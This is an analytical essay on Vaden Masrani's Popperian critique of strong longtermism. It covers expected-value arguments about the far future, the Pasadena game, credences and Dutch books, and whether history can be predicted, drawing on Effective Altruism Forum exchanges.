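# Vaden Masrani's "A Case Against Strong Longtermism" and the Popperian objection to far-future expected value

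## What does strong longtermism claim, and what did Masrani object to?

Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, effects on the very long-run future matter most. Its defenders define the very long run as starting about a hundred years from now, and it may last a billion years or more. The view comes out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. The view supports work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In December 2020 Vaden Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, criticised strong longtermism in his essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, he objected mainly to the method of multiplying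 small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people and acting on the product.

### The 2019 argument

Masrani was answering *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argue that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of a fairly small group whose effects on the very long-run future are best. "Best" means best ex ante, judging by what the chooser can know beforehand. The thesis has an axiological version, about which options are better, and a deontic version, about which options one ought to choose. Most of the dispute concerns the axiological version, because the case for the deontic version builds on it.

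The argument assumes that the expected number of future people is vast and that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes. Suppose civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with 10 billion people in each century. Survival would mean 10¹⁷ people over those 10⁷ centuries, so the expected number is 10¹⁵, or a quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill call this figure conservative because it leaves out any settlement of space. The second assumption rules out pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, rather than because it is less certain.

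If two actions differ in value by an average of S per year over the next t years, and L per year from then until history ends in year T, the total difference is t·S + (T − t)·L. With t at 100 years and an expected future of 10 million years (1% of a billion), the second term covers about 100,000 times as many years as the first. An action can therefore match the best near-term total if its average yearly effect on the far future is only one hundred-thousandth as large. Greaves and MacAskill call this "a very low bar", but it is low only if effects last, and they regard the possibility that effects fade as the most serious objection to their view. They respond by looking for events that would keep the world in one condition or another for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and others are a lasting world government and an artificial intelligence with unchangeable goals.

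### Shivani's $10,000

To compare options Greaves and MacAskill use expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For an action A with n possible outcomes,

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where p is the probability of an outcome and v its value. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. The probabilities need not come from counting past cases. They can be credences, degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1, and for unprecedented events there is little else to use.

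The paper's example is a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as possible, by any means. If $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and 10¹⁵ future lives are at stake, the grants would save 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation. Shivani's gift is one hundred-thousandth of the $1 billion, so it would save 100,000 lives in expectation if the effect scales with the money.

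A second calculation concerns grants meant to improve a future world government. Shivani assumes a 1% probability that such a government will arise within the century. She also assumes that $1 billion in grants would raise average well-being under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. The expected benefit is equivalent to saving 10 million lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives for $10,000. Spending $10,000 on malaria nets, at $3,500 a life, would save about 3.

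Masrani says in a footnote that Shivani would not have had to move her money if Greaves and MacAskill had assumed only ten trillion future people. That is true of the world-government estimate, which would drop to one life, but the AI estimate would still be 1,000. Nets would save more lives in expectation than AI grants only if the expected future population fell below about 29 billion, which is less than three centuries' worth of people at the paper's rate. The AI result depends much more on the 0.001%, which Greaves and MacAskill introduce with the word "suppose". Masrani's complaint about invented numbers is stronger against that figure than against the quadrillion.

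In the forum thread under Masrani's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a defender of longtermism and a mathematician by training, pointed out another weakness: the comparison counts the long-run effects of AI grants but only the short-run effects of nets. A child who survives malaria may have descendants and will change the local economy a little, and those effects also continue into the future, for better or worse. So comparing 100,000 with 3 does not show that AI grants are better overall.

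Strictly, the argument does not need to settle whether bed nets are among the best options for the long run. If the best available long-run gain is at least ten times the best available short-run gain, and no option does net harm in the short run, then whichever option is best overall must have at least nine tenths of the best long-run gain. Its short-run gain can make up for a shortfall of one tenth at most. That establishes the thesis as Greaves and MacAskill define it. Cotton-Barratt thought it a minor fault that someone reading only the Shivani passage could miss this. That judgment is a little generous, because Greaves and MacAskill also imagine Adam, a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics, and they reason about his choice from what "might make it better" for Shivani to fund AI safety than poverty reduction. Masrani quoted that passage too, and it does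 invite the overall comparison.

### The essay and the series

Masrani posted the essay on a personal site and on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoping that Greaves and MacAskill would respond. Ben Chugg, who had commented on drafts, discussed it with him that month in episode 17 of *Increments*, the podcast they host together. On 26 December Chugg published a companion post, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020), which argues that focusing on the long term destroys the means by which people make progress. Replies on the forum were long and often technical. Masrani answered them with three more essays in the same series, in February, March and July 2021. The first two are about probability and belief, and the third, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), is about prediction.

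The objections in the opening essay come to this:

- The expected value of the far future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no probability measure over them (a rule that assigns probabilities consistently to sets of outcomes, with a total of 1).
- Longtermists invent their probabilities and then compare the results with figures that rest on measurement.
- Nobody can predict the course of human history, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.
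- People should prefer good things to happen sooner.
- With no data to constrain the numbers, a longtermist can always adjust them to beat a rival cause, so nothing could refute the argument.
- The view excuses neglect of present suffering and will go on excusing it, since there will always be a next thousand years.

Masrani's paraphrase of the view is stronger than the original. He writes that for strong longtermists the far future is "the only thing we should think about". Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one can "in the first instance often simply ignore" effects within the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers. "In the first instance" and "often" weaken the claim, but it is still startling. Cotton-Barratt, who thinks strong longtermism is probably correct, would not accept the claim literally, because almost everything anyone can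 guess about the far future depends on what they expect in the next hundred years.

### Popper and the Bayesians

Most of these objections come from a disagreement about knowledge. Bayesian epistemology is the view that rational belief consists of credences, or degrees of belief, that obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence. Under Bayes's rule, the new credence in a hypothesis is the old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 1% credence, and then sees evidence ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, should raise that credence to about 9%. A Bayesian can have a credence about anything, including how many people will be alive in a million years, and can make decisions by using these credences to calculate the expected value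 of each option.

Critical rationalism is Popper's view that knowledge grows by guesses and criticism, never by making a theory probable. In the last essay of the series, Masrani illustrates it with a drug trial. If ginger sweets do no better than a placebo against headaches, the trial has refuted the theory that they work. If paracetamol does better, we have learned only that the theory that it works has survived another attempt at refutation. On this view, a credence in an untested claim carries no knowledge. Masrani describes Bayesian epistemology as "bayesian statistics, minus the data". That fairly describes Shivani's estimate for world government, but it is unfair as a definition, because Bayes's rule is meant for learning from data.

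Masrani also takes from Popper the argument against predicting history and the political maxim that it is better to fight concrete evils than to build a distant ideal. Deutsch is the source of the account of Bayesian epistemology that Masrani attacks, and of the argument about infinite sets, which Masrani adapts from the book *The Beginning of Infinity*.

### Should good things come sooner?

The objection about timing is the weakest of the six, though Greaves and MacAskill need the assumption it attacks. They say their argument "would not get off the ground" with a positive rate of pure time preference. To show this, they discount future well-being at 1% a year and hold population and average well-being constant forever. They report that all well-being after year 100 then amounts to only about one third of the well-being in the next 100 years.

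That figure is wrong. With continuous discounting at 1% a year, the share of well-being that falls after year 100 is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The first century accounts for the other 63%, so the later period is worth 58% as much as the first century. The authors seem to have divided by the wrong quantity, and Masrani quotes the passage without commenting on the figure. Their point still stands, because discounting takes the far future from being worth many thousands of times as much as the first century to being worth less than it. The result depends heavily on the rate, though, and at 0.1% a year the period after year 100 would still be worth about nine and a half times as much as the first century.

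Masrani argues for a positive discount rate on the grounds that the further out one looks, the less likely it is that anyone will be there to benefit. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who wrote the institute's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, replied in the thread that this is uncertainty, which longtermists already count. The quadrillion figure supports Thornley's reply, since it is 10¹⁷ people reduced by 99% to allow for civilisation ending early. Pure time preference would be a further discount.

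Thornley gives an example that isolates the further discount. A villain has hidden a time-bomb in a school classroom, and in a year it will kill 30 children. We then learn that the bomb will kill 30 children in ten years instead. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the second prospect is about 9% less bad, but hardly anyone would feel 9% less horrified. The results are even harder to accept over longer periods. Thornley cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that, at the same rate, one death 6,000 years from now would matter far more than a billion deaths 9,000 years from now.

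Chugg largely agreed with Thornley about time preference, but objected that such examples stipulate that the children will exist and that the bomb will go off, while nobody choosing a charity has that kind of knowledge. Thornley accepted that the long-run consequences of almost all actions are so hard to predict that their expected value is roughly zero, but held that a few actions are exceptions.

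Masrani also favours the present because it is the only time anyone can help. That is true, but people can also act now on distant dangers. The part of the objection that survives concerns the size of the future. A constant yearly risk of extinction shrinks the expected population just as a discount rate would. If the risk were 1% every year for ever, the expected future would be about 100 years and 10 billion lives, and Shivani's AI grant would save one life where the nets would save three. At 0.1%, the grant would save ten. Expecting a quadrillion lives requires believing there is some real chance that the yearly risk falls close to zero and stays there. A zero rate of time preference does not support that forecast.

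### The paper after 2021

Greaves and MacAskill rewrote *The case for strong longtermism* in 2021. Masrani reported that July that they had removed the Shivani example and the line about ignoring the first 100 or 1,000 years, and had replaced the quadrillion figure with six scenarios. His report is only partly right, because they cut the "ignore" sentence but kept a milder claim that, where the thesis holds, one can find the near-best options by first looking only at far-future effects. They now add that near-future benefits are not small in any absolute sense. They also say their argument does not rule out that nets are the best thing for the far future too, though they think this unlikely. This concession deals with Cotton-Barratt's point about what the calculations leave out.

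The revised paper's main example is now a society deciding how to spend its money. Shivani, the previous main example, now appears with Adam in a section on individuals, and her calculation about world government is gone. The forum notice of the revision, *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* (2021), also mentions a new section on fanaticism, which concerns tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

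The six scenarios come from a report by the researcher Toby Newberry:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
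| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Masrani calls this "false linearity", the error of assuming that a trend will continue for ever, and says Greaves and MacAskill make it six times. But multiplying a duration by an average number of lives per century is just arithmetic, and the guesswork is in the two inputs. Greaves and MacAskill concede a more damaging point, that the largest scenario given any credence at all tends to determine the total. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ expected lives, a billion times the 2019 figure. A credence of one in a trillion in the Milky Way scenario without digital life would be enough to produce it. They also calculate with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

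Saving a life with bed nets now costs $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of a catastrophe over the coming century at no less than 0.1% and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such cases, which again gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 then does as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate, or 100 lives on the restricted one, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. On the restricted estimate, $100 saves 0.00003 lives if spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids and 0.02 if spent on pandemic preparedness. Only AI spending then does more good than nets, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for AI safety work.

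The thesis now has two parts, both about the most important decisions people face today. An option can be close to the best overall only if it is also close to the best for the far future, and any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The 2019 version referred to a wide class of decisions, but Greaves and MacAskill now argue for three: how a society spends money that can go to any cause, how an individual spends such money, and which career a person chooses. The paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Christian Tarsney state the thesis in one line from a 2023 version: "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". Greaves and MacAskill say that the thesis does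 not presuppose expected value, but every figure they offer in its support is an expected value.

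## Is the expected value of the far future undefined?

Masrani argues that the expected value of the far future is undefined, which would be a serious problem for strong longtermism. We can extend any finite list of possible futures by adding one in which somebody suddenly shouts "1!", another in which somebody shouts "2!", and so on. So there are infinitely many possible futures, even if the universe will end.

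Suppose an infinite row of balls alternates between white and black, and the black ones stand for futures in which some catastrophe has wiped us out. Half the balls seem to be black. But because the black balls never run out, the same balls can be rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one, and then two thirds seem to be black. Other arrangements give 4/5 or 5/6. Masrani concludes that the probability of drawing a black ball has no meaning here. The same would be true of probabilities over possible futures, and of any expected value calculated from them.

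### Infinitely many futures

In the thread under Masrani's essay, Max Daniel, a defender of longtermism, pointed out that calling the far future's expected value undefined could mean either that no probability measure exists on the set of possible futures, or that many exist and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to pick one. When another commenter asked Masrani which he meant, he answered "Yup, the latter".

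That was the right choice, because probability measures over infinitely many futures do exist. For example, the future in which someone shouts the number n can have probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and because none of them is negative, they add up to 1 in any order. If the odd-numbered futures are painted black, the probability of black is 2/3, whatever order the futures are listed in.

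The balls example does rule out giving each future an equal probability, because the probabilities would add up to either infinity or zero instead of one. So nobody can get these probabilities by counting, but people often get probabilities in other ways. Daniel's example is a radioactive atom, which could decay at any of infinitely many moments. Physicists use the exponential distribution for the decay time because they have good evidence for it. A coin has only two outcomes and still allows infinitely many measures (50/50, 60/40 and so on). We need evidence to choose a measure in both cases, so that need has very little to do with whether the number of outcomes is infinite.

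Masrani more or less agreed. He said the other core part of his argument was the lack of data, because data give a measure "something to be wrong about", which is a reasonable objection but no longer a mathematical one.

### Too much and too little

Daniel and Thornley both argued that the objection would also rule out everyday probability judgments. Daniel was giving a Christmas party the next day. If probabilities are meaningless because a housemate might walk in and shout any number, Daniel could not say how many guests were likely to come. Thornley argued that somebody could also shout any number while a die is in the air, but if you can bet on rolling a 1 with either a six-sided die or a twenty-sided one, you should obviously choose the six-sided die.

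Chugg replied that we only care about six results when we roll a die. Thornley answered that longtermists can simplify in the same way, by considering whether humanity goes extinct before 2100 and ignoring the shouting.

This rescues the probabilities, but an expected value also needs a value for each group of futures:

EV = P(extinct) × value if extinct + P(survive) × average value if we survive

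The last term is itself an expectation over everything that might happen after 2100, so it still involves infinitely many futures. Nobody has fixed the payout on survival in advance, as a bookmaker does for a bet on a die. Thornley offered the two-way split only as a way of finding a lower bound. We could get one by counting just the first quadrillion people, but only if we assume that whatever comes after them is not bad enough to cancel them out. Cotton-Barratt thought the case for the long run would survive an artificial cap on the size of possible futures. A cap on how good or bad things can get does guarantee a definite expected value, but it may also largely determine that value.

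Cotton-Barratt's other complaint was that the argument proves too little. If we were certain that the universe was finite and would end by some known date, the expected values would be defined. Masrani would presumably still object to Shivani's calculations, so the infinity can't be his real objection. Masrani replied that physical limits come in later, when we assign probability zero to whatever is impossible. But outcomes with probability zero add nothing to an expected value, so if physics leaves finitely many possible futures, the sum has finitely many nonzero terms.

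Still, Cotton-Barratt does need the known date. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that the expected length of the future can be infinite even if the future is certain to end. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, with every value between zero and 1% equally likely. If the risk is h, the expected length of the future is 1/h years. Risks between 0.5% and 1% then contribute about 69 years to the overall average, risks between 0.25% and 0.5% contribute another 69, and each further halving adds the same amount, so the average is infinite.

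### The Pasadena game

So probabilities can be in perfect order while the expected value is not. The standard example is the Pasadena game, which Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum*, took up after the first round of replies. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n. You win that amount if n is odd and lose it if n is even, so you win 2, lose 2, win 8/3, lose 4, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

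1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order the series adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. If you instead repeatedly take one positive term and then two negative ones, the same numbers add up to half of that. They can be reordered to add up to anything, because the positive terms alone have an infinite total, and so do the negative ones. You can pick any target, add positive terms until you pass it, add negative terms until you drop back below it, and keep going. The steps shrink towards zero, so the running total settles on the target. Reordering the balls didn't affect a well-chosen measure, but here the total depends on the order, so there is no expected value.

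Even a tiny chance of being offered this game is enough to make the expected value of an ordinary choice undefined. Masrani quotes a passage from Colyvan and Hájek's *Making Ado Without Expectations* about choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If there is any chance that a Pasadena game will follow the pizza, one term in the expected value of pizza is undefined, and it stays undefined when multiplied by a tiny probability. The same is true of the Chinese food.

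The Pasadena game is a problem for expected value theory, but it is no worse for longtermists than for anyone else. When Masrani raised the game on the forum in *Proving too much* (2021), one commenter saw no reason to think Pasadena games were more likely in a thousand years than today. Masrani had earlier described Shivani's choice as comparing 3 lives with "NaN", the computing term for "not a number". Cotton-Barratt replied that once we include the indirect effects of the nets, we are comparing NaN with NaN.

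Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* gives a version that does depend on the far future. Suppose our descendants spread out in clusters so far apart that no single disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The expected total number of years the clusters last is then infinite. If life in them might turn out good or bad on average, the expected value has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, so it is undefined. Any nonzero credence in this model makes the expected value of every option we have undefined, so we could not even say that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good.

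Wilkinson finds that conclusion absurd, and so looks for a better theory. There are several candidates:

- **Cancel what the options share.** If two options carry the same troublesome prospect, we can ignore it and compare the rest. One refinement, relative expectation theory, lines up the two options' outcomes from worst to best and averages the differences. Wilkinson shows that it can tell us to save a life today, but cannot compare options that differ in the chance of extinction, which is the comparison longtermists care about most.
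- **Imagine many plays.** Over many repetitions, the average payoff of the Pasadena game is increasingly likely to be close to ln 2. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, argues that such a figure may be a very poor guide to a single play, and history happens only once.
- **Use stochastic dominance.** One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. This involves no expected values. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that if we are uncertain enough about how much value the world contains anyway, dominance brings back most of the ordinary verdicts of expected value theory. It does not require us to chase tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.
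- **Use infinite numbers.** Ord assigns values to sums that have no finite total, using the hyperreals, a number system with many different infinities. Order still matters, though. Ord gets one infinite value for a well-known coin game by adding up its payoffs by size, and a much larger one by adding them up by number of tosses.

Wilkinson concludes that a stronger extension of expected value theory can handle the hard cases, including extinction. So the far future may lack an expected value in the textbook sense, but we may still be able to compare actions that affect it. Tarsney's proposal is more awkward for longtermists, because it handles everyday decisions but not necessarily decisions about the far future.

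Masrani accepts that a longtermist can assume there will be no Pasadena games and pick a measure over futures. Statisticians make assumptions like these all the time. But he says the longtermist then has to defend those assumptions with data or a physical theory.

### Must every belief have a number?

Thornley thought we have no choice about assigning probabilities, because anyone who refuses is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.9 in both a claim and its denial. They would pay 90 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the claim is true and the other worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.80 and get $1 back. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy the two tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1, so they can avoid a sure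 loss only if their credences add up to 1.

But this argument only constrains the credences of people who have them and will bet on either side at the matching price. Someone who won't name a price never buys the tickets, so the argument doesn't show that we should have credences, as another commenter pointed out to Thornley.

Masrani makes a similar point by a less reliable route. He says that Dutch book arguments rest on Cox's theorem, which has three premises:

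1. Every belief has a strength that a single real number can express.
2. The strength of belief in "not P" depends only on the strength of belief in P.
3. The strength of belief in "P and Q" depends only on the strength of belief in Q and of belief in P given Q.

Under these premises (and some technical conditions), degrees of belief must behave like probabilities, apart from a possible change of scale. Masrani calls the first premise the credence assumption and declines to make it. He says that no law of nature requires it and that the Dutch books also disappear once we drop it.

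Masrani is wrong about how the Dutch book argument relates to Cox's. The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and its premises are about which bets a person would consider fair. Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, sets it out without using Cox's second or third premise. The mistake does little damage to Masrani's case, because both arguments assume a person who already has numerical credences, and he rejects that assumption. Mahtani criticizes Dutch book arguments more strongly than his case requires. She argues that a "guaranteed" loss can mean several different things, and that the theorems therefore can't justify any principle of rationality. On one reading, you are open to a Dutch book just for being less than certain that George Orwell was Eric Blair.

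Masrani prefers to treat probability as an optional tool. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because that is useful, and we might use other numbers if the die were landing in sand. For important decisions, he talks to people, asks for advice and tries to think of new options, then exposes the ideas to criticism. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he adds that nobody could make every decision by expected value. To choose between tea and coffee by calculation, you must first decide which consequences to list and what numbers to give them, and making those decisions by calculation would require further decisions of the same kind, without end.

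This shows that judgment is needed at some point, but calculation may still be a useful step after that. Cotton-Barratt notes that rough probabilities seem to serve people well with seat belts and in financial trading. Treating calculation as an optional tool does make things harder for longtermists, though, because people come to trust a tool by seeing it work, and nobody will find out in time whether a calculation about the next million years has worked.

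Giving up precise credences does not settle the matter either. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Freitas-Groff considers a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. They calculate each option's expected value under the probabilities least favourable to it, among those they take seriously, and choose the option with the highest result. Freitas-Groff thinks this would probably lead to a longtermism that concentrates on preventing the worst futures. He adds that such rules have their own drawbacks, since people who follow them will sometimes prefer not to learn relevant facts.

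But if the probabilities they take seriously include some on which the AI grant achieves nothing, the rule favours the nets, because in that worst case the grant adds no lives and the nets still add three. So the result depends on which possibilities a person is willing to dismiss, and the rule doesn't specify which ones they should dismiss.

### Invented and measured numbers

Masrani's remaining objection is about data. He would allow us to compare guesses with other guesses, but not with measurements. Cotton-Barratt sympathised, but pointed out that the estimates for nets also contain some subjective judgments. Chugg, in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, accepts that the difference is one of degree, and says we should be more sceptical the more an estimate relies on subjective judgment.

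Chugg's larger objection is that longtermists can always change the inputs to get the answer they want. If you think AI safety work has almost no chance of helping, a longtermist can assume more future people and win "every time". Masrani gives a more far-fetched example, a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 that causes unfathomable suffering. However low you set your credence, he can raise the suffering until you are obliged to give your income to preventing the war. A Bayesian can reply that credence should fall as the claimed stakes rise, and if it falls fast enough, the product of the two shrinks. But the rules of probability don't require it to fall that fast.

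We can work out how much room the numbers leave. At $3,500 a life, $1 billion spent on nets saves about 286,000 people. With 10¹⁵ future lives at stake, the reduction in extinction risk that would save as many in expectation is

286,000 ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 in 10 billion

Greaves and MacAskill assume a figure of 0.001%, which is about 35,000 times larger than the figure at which AI safety would be only as effective as bed nets. Chugg writes that AI safety would still be "more than twice as effective" as nets if the figure were 0.00001%, but he greatly understates the difference, since it would be about 350 times as effective.

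Thornley sees this margin as a strength. He says that to reject the conclusion, you must be almost certain that clever people with billions of pounds could not reduce the risk even slightly. But you could also doubt whether their efforts would lower the risk or raise it. A grant that accidentally raised the risk by 3 in 10 billion would lose as many lives in expectation as the nets save, and no data could distinguish that grant from one that lowered the risk by the same amount.

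The phrase "every time" is still too strong. Fin Moorhouse replied to Chugg that the estimates are very uncertain but not arbitrary. The largest population figures would have to come down, for example, if settling space proved impossible or if the yearly risk of extinction were sure to stay high. Evidence can therefore count against the argument, although the most important evidence is very hard to get.

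A commenter called Linch suggested also checking how well people's past forecasts have turned out. If someone's 10% predictions come true half the time, we have good reason to distrust their one-in-a-billion predictions. Chugg preferred to judge the arguments directly rather than defer to anyone's past success. This is an odd position for a follower of Popper, since a forecast that can fail in public is the sort of test Popper wanted.

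Linch admitted that checking probabilities directly against results means little when the probabilities are very small, possibly even at one in a thousand. At 3 in 10 billion, we would need more than three billion forecasts before we could expect one to come true. Longtermists can break the number into larger factors, as Greaves and MacAskill did in 2021 when they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe and the share of cases that money would avert. The first factor, at 0.1%, is at the limit Linch suggested. The second has no track record because nobody can observe the catastrophes that a grant prevented.

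## Can the long-run future of humanity be predicted?

Masrani believes Karl Popper proved in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the long-run future is unpredictable in principle. If that is right, there is no point in looking for a better forecasting track record. Historicism is Popper's name for the belief that social science can and should predict the course of history. He had communism and fascism in mind, and he dedicated the book to the people who died because others believed in laws of historical destiny.

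Popper's summary of the argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So no science of history can forecast events in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

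The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

### A machine that predicts itself

Popper found the second step convincing without a proof, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also gave a proof in chapter 22 of *The Open Universe*, and credited the idea to a conversation with Alan Turing in about 1950. Flodorner, a commenter on Masrani's first essay, wrote out the steps.

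Imagine two identical machines, Tell and Told, that always predict correctly. They need time to work out and write down an answer, and longer answers take more time. At noon, Tell starts predicting the exact state Told will be in at one o'clock, including anything Told has written by then. Also at noon, Told starts making the same prediction about a third identical machine. Tell and Told therefore start in the same state, and their states remain identical as they work.

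Suppose Told finishes writing at one o'clock. Tell's answer has to describe Told's whole state, including Told's finished answer, so it must be the longer of the two. Tell will therefore still be writing at one. But the machines are in step, so Tell must have finished too, which is a contradiction. If Told has written nothing by one, then neither has Tell, and the prediction is late. Since Told is a copy of Tell, Popper concludes that no machine can finish predicting its own future output before producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he applied this result to whole societies, arguing that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

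Flodorner doubted that the proof applies that broadly. It concerns exact predictions of a machine's complete state, and a prediction that left out the other machine's written answer might avoid the contradiction. If the proof did rule out partial or probabilistic predictions, it is hard to see how we could predict anything, including that the sun will still exist in a thousand years.

Later work supports Flodorner's reading. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves limits on prediction that hold in any universe containing predictors, even a finite one without chaos. For example, a machine that must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?" will be wrong either way. But as the earlier *Physical limits of inference* (2007) makes clear, such proofs rule out a method that is *always* correct, and weather forecasters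 don't claim to have one. Wolpert also extends the theory to probabilities, with a result about the product of two devices' chances of error, but this falls far short of showing that nobody can make a useful forecast about extinction.

Another commenter gave Masrani a small example of predicting future knowledge with probabilities. If you are about to flip a coin, there is a 50% chance that in a minute you will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that you will have some knowledge, not what it will be. In the same way, we can predict that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity without being able to write down their theory. Daniel pointed out that the 50% does give some information about content, because we would expect to know the result whatever the odds were. Daniel is right about the coin, but we cannot list the theories physicists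 might come up with in the way we can list the results of a coin flip in advance.

### The wheel and the television

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a better example for Masrani's side in *After Virtue*. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the speaker invents it by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because part of predicting it is explaining what it is.

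The example applies to predicting the full concept of an invention, but not to describing it roughly in advance. An article on Mises Wire notes that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. The Stone Age speaker could likewise have predicted "an easier way to move heavy loads" without inventing anything. Such a forecast could still help someone decide whether to clear a road.

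David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Popper's proof supports. He thinks that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" (quoted in Zender's *The Unknowable Future*). In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he distinguishes prediction, which follows from what we now know, from prophecy, which Times Higher Education's review of the book attributes to a failure to imagine future knowledge. His example of prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson's announcement in 1894 that the important fundamental laws had all been discovered.

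This seems too strong. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. Every trial produces new knowledge, but an investor who relies on that figure will do better than one who ignores it. Deutsch could reply that the figure holds only while people keep finding and testing drugs in much the same way. That is a fair reply, and it matters more the further ahead we look, because the assumption is reasonable for the next five years but not for the next ten thousand.

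### What do longtermists need to predict?

Daniel asked why longtermists couldn't settle for the conditional predictions that Popper allowed. One such prediction is "If humanity dies out, it will stay extinct", which is very safe because nobody would be left to learn how to reverse the extinction. So the kind of lasting difference Greaves and MacAskill look for could be predictable even if the details of history are not.

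Before giving money to prevent extinction, Shivani, the donor in Greaves and MacAskill's example, has to believe that the survivors' future would be long and on the whole good, and that her grant makes extinction less likely. Both beliefs depend on what people later discover. New knowledge might remove the danger she is worried about, or show that her remedy makes it worse. She can still rationally have an opinion about this, but Popper's argument gives her good reason to hold it tentatively.

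Masrani goes further and treats longtermism as a new form of historicism. Popper described Marxism as a prophecy joined to a moral command: "Help to bring about the inevitable!" Masrani sees the same combination in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which says that humanity must first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what future it wants, and that "the rest can wait". The comparison is unfair on one important point, because people who work to prevent extinction believe that history could go either way. Their work would be unnecessary if survival were inevitable. Masrani's worry about neglecting present suffering doesn't depend on the charge of historicism.

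### Laws, trends and the climate

Daniel's best counterexample was climate change. By 2100 people will have learned a great deal about batteries, carbon capture and how societies adapt to heat. Nobody can predict those discoveries in Popper's sense, yet few people conclude that climate policy is pointless. Daniel thought that forecasts about climate and AI differed "in degree but not in kind". We can project warming if emissions continue, and we can also estimate when a given sum of money will buy as much computing power as a brain if Moore's law continues. (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.)

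Masrani replied that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061. Trends can stop, but *The Population Bomb* predicted famines in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing and technology would not improve. Popper thought that confusing trends with laws was the central mistake of historicism.

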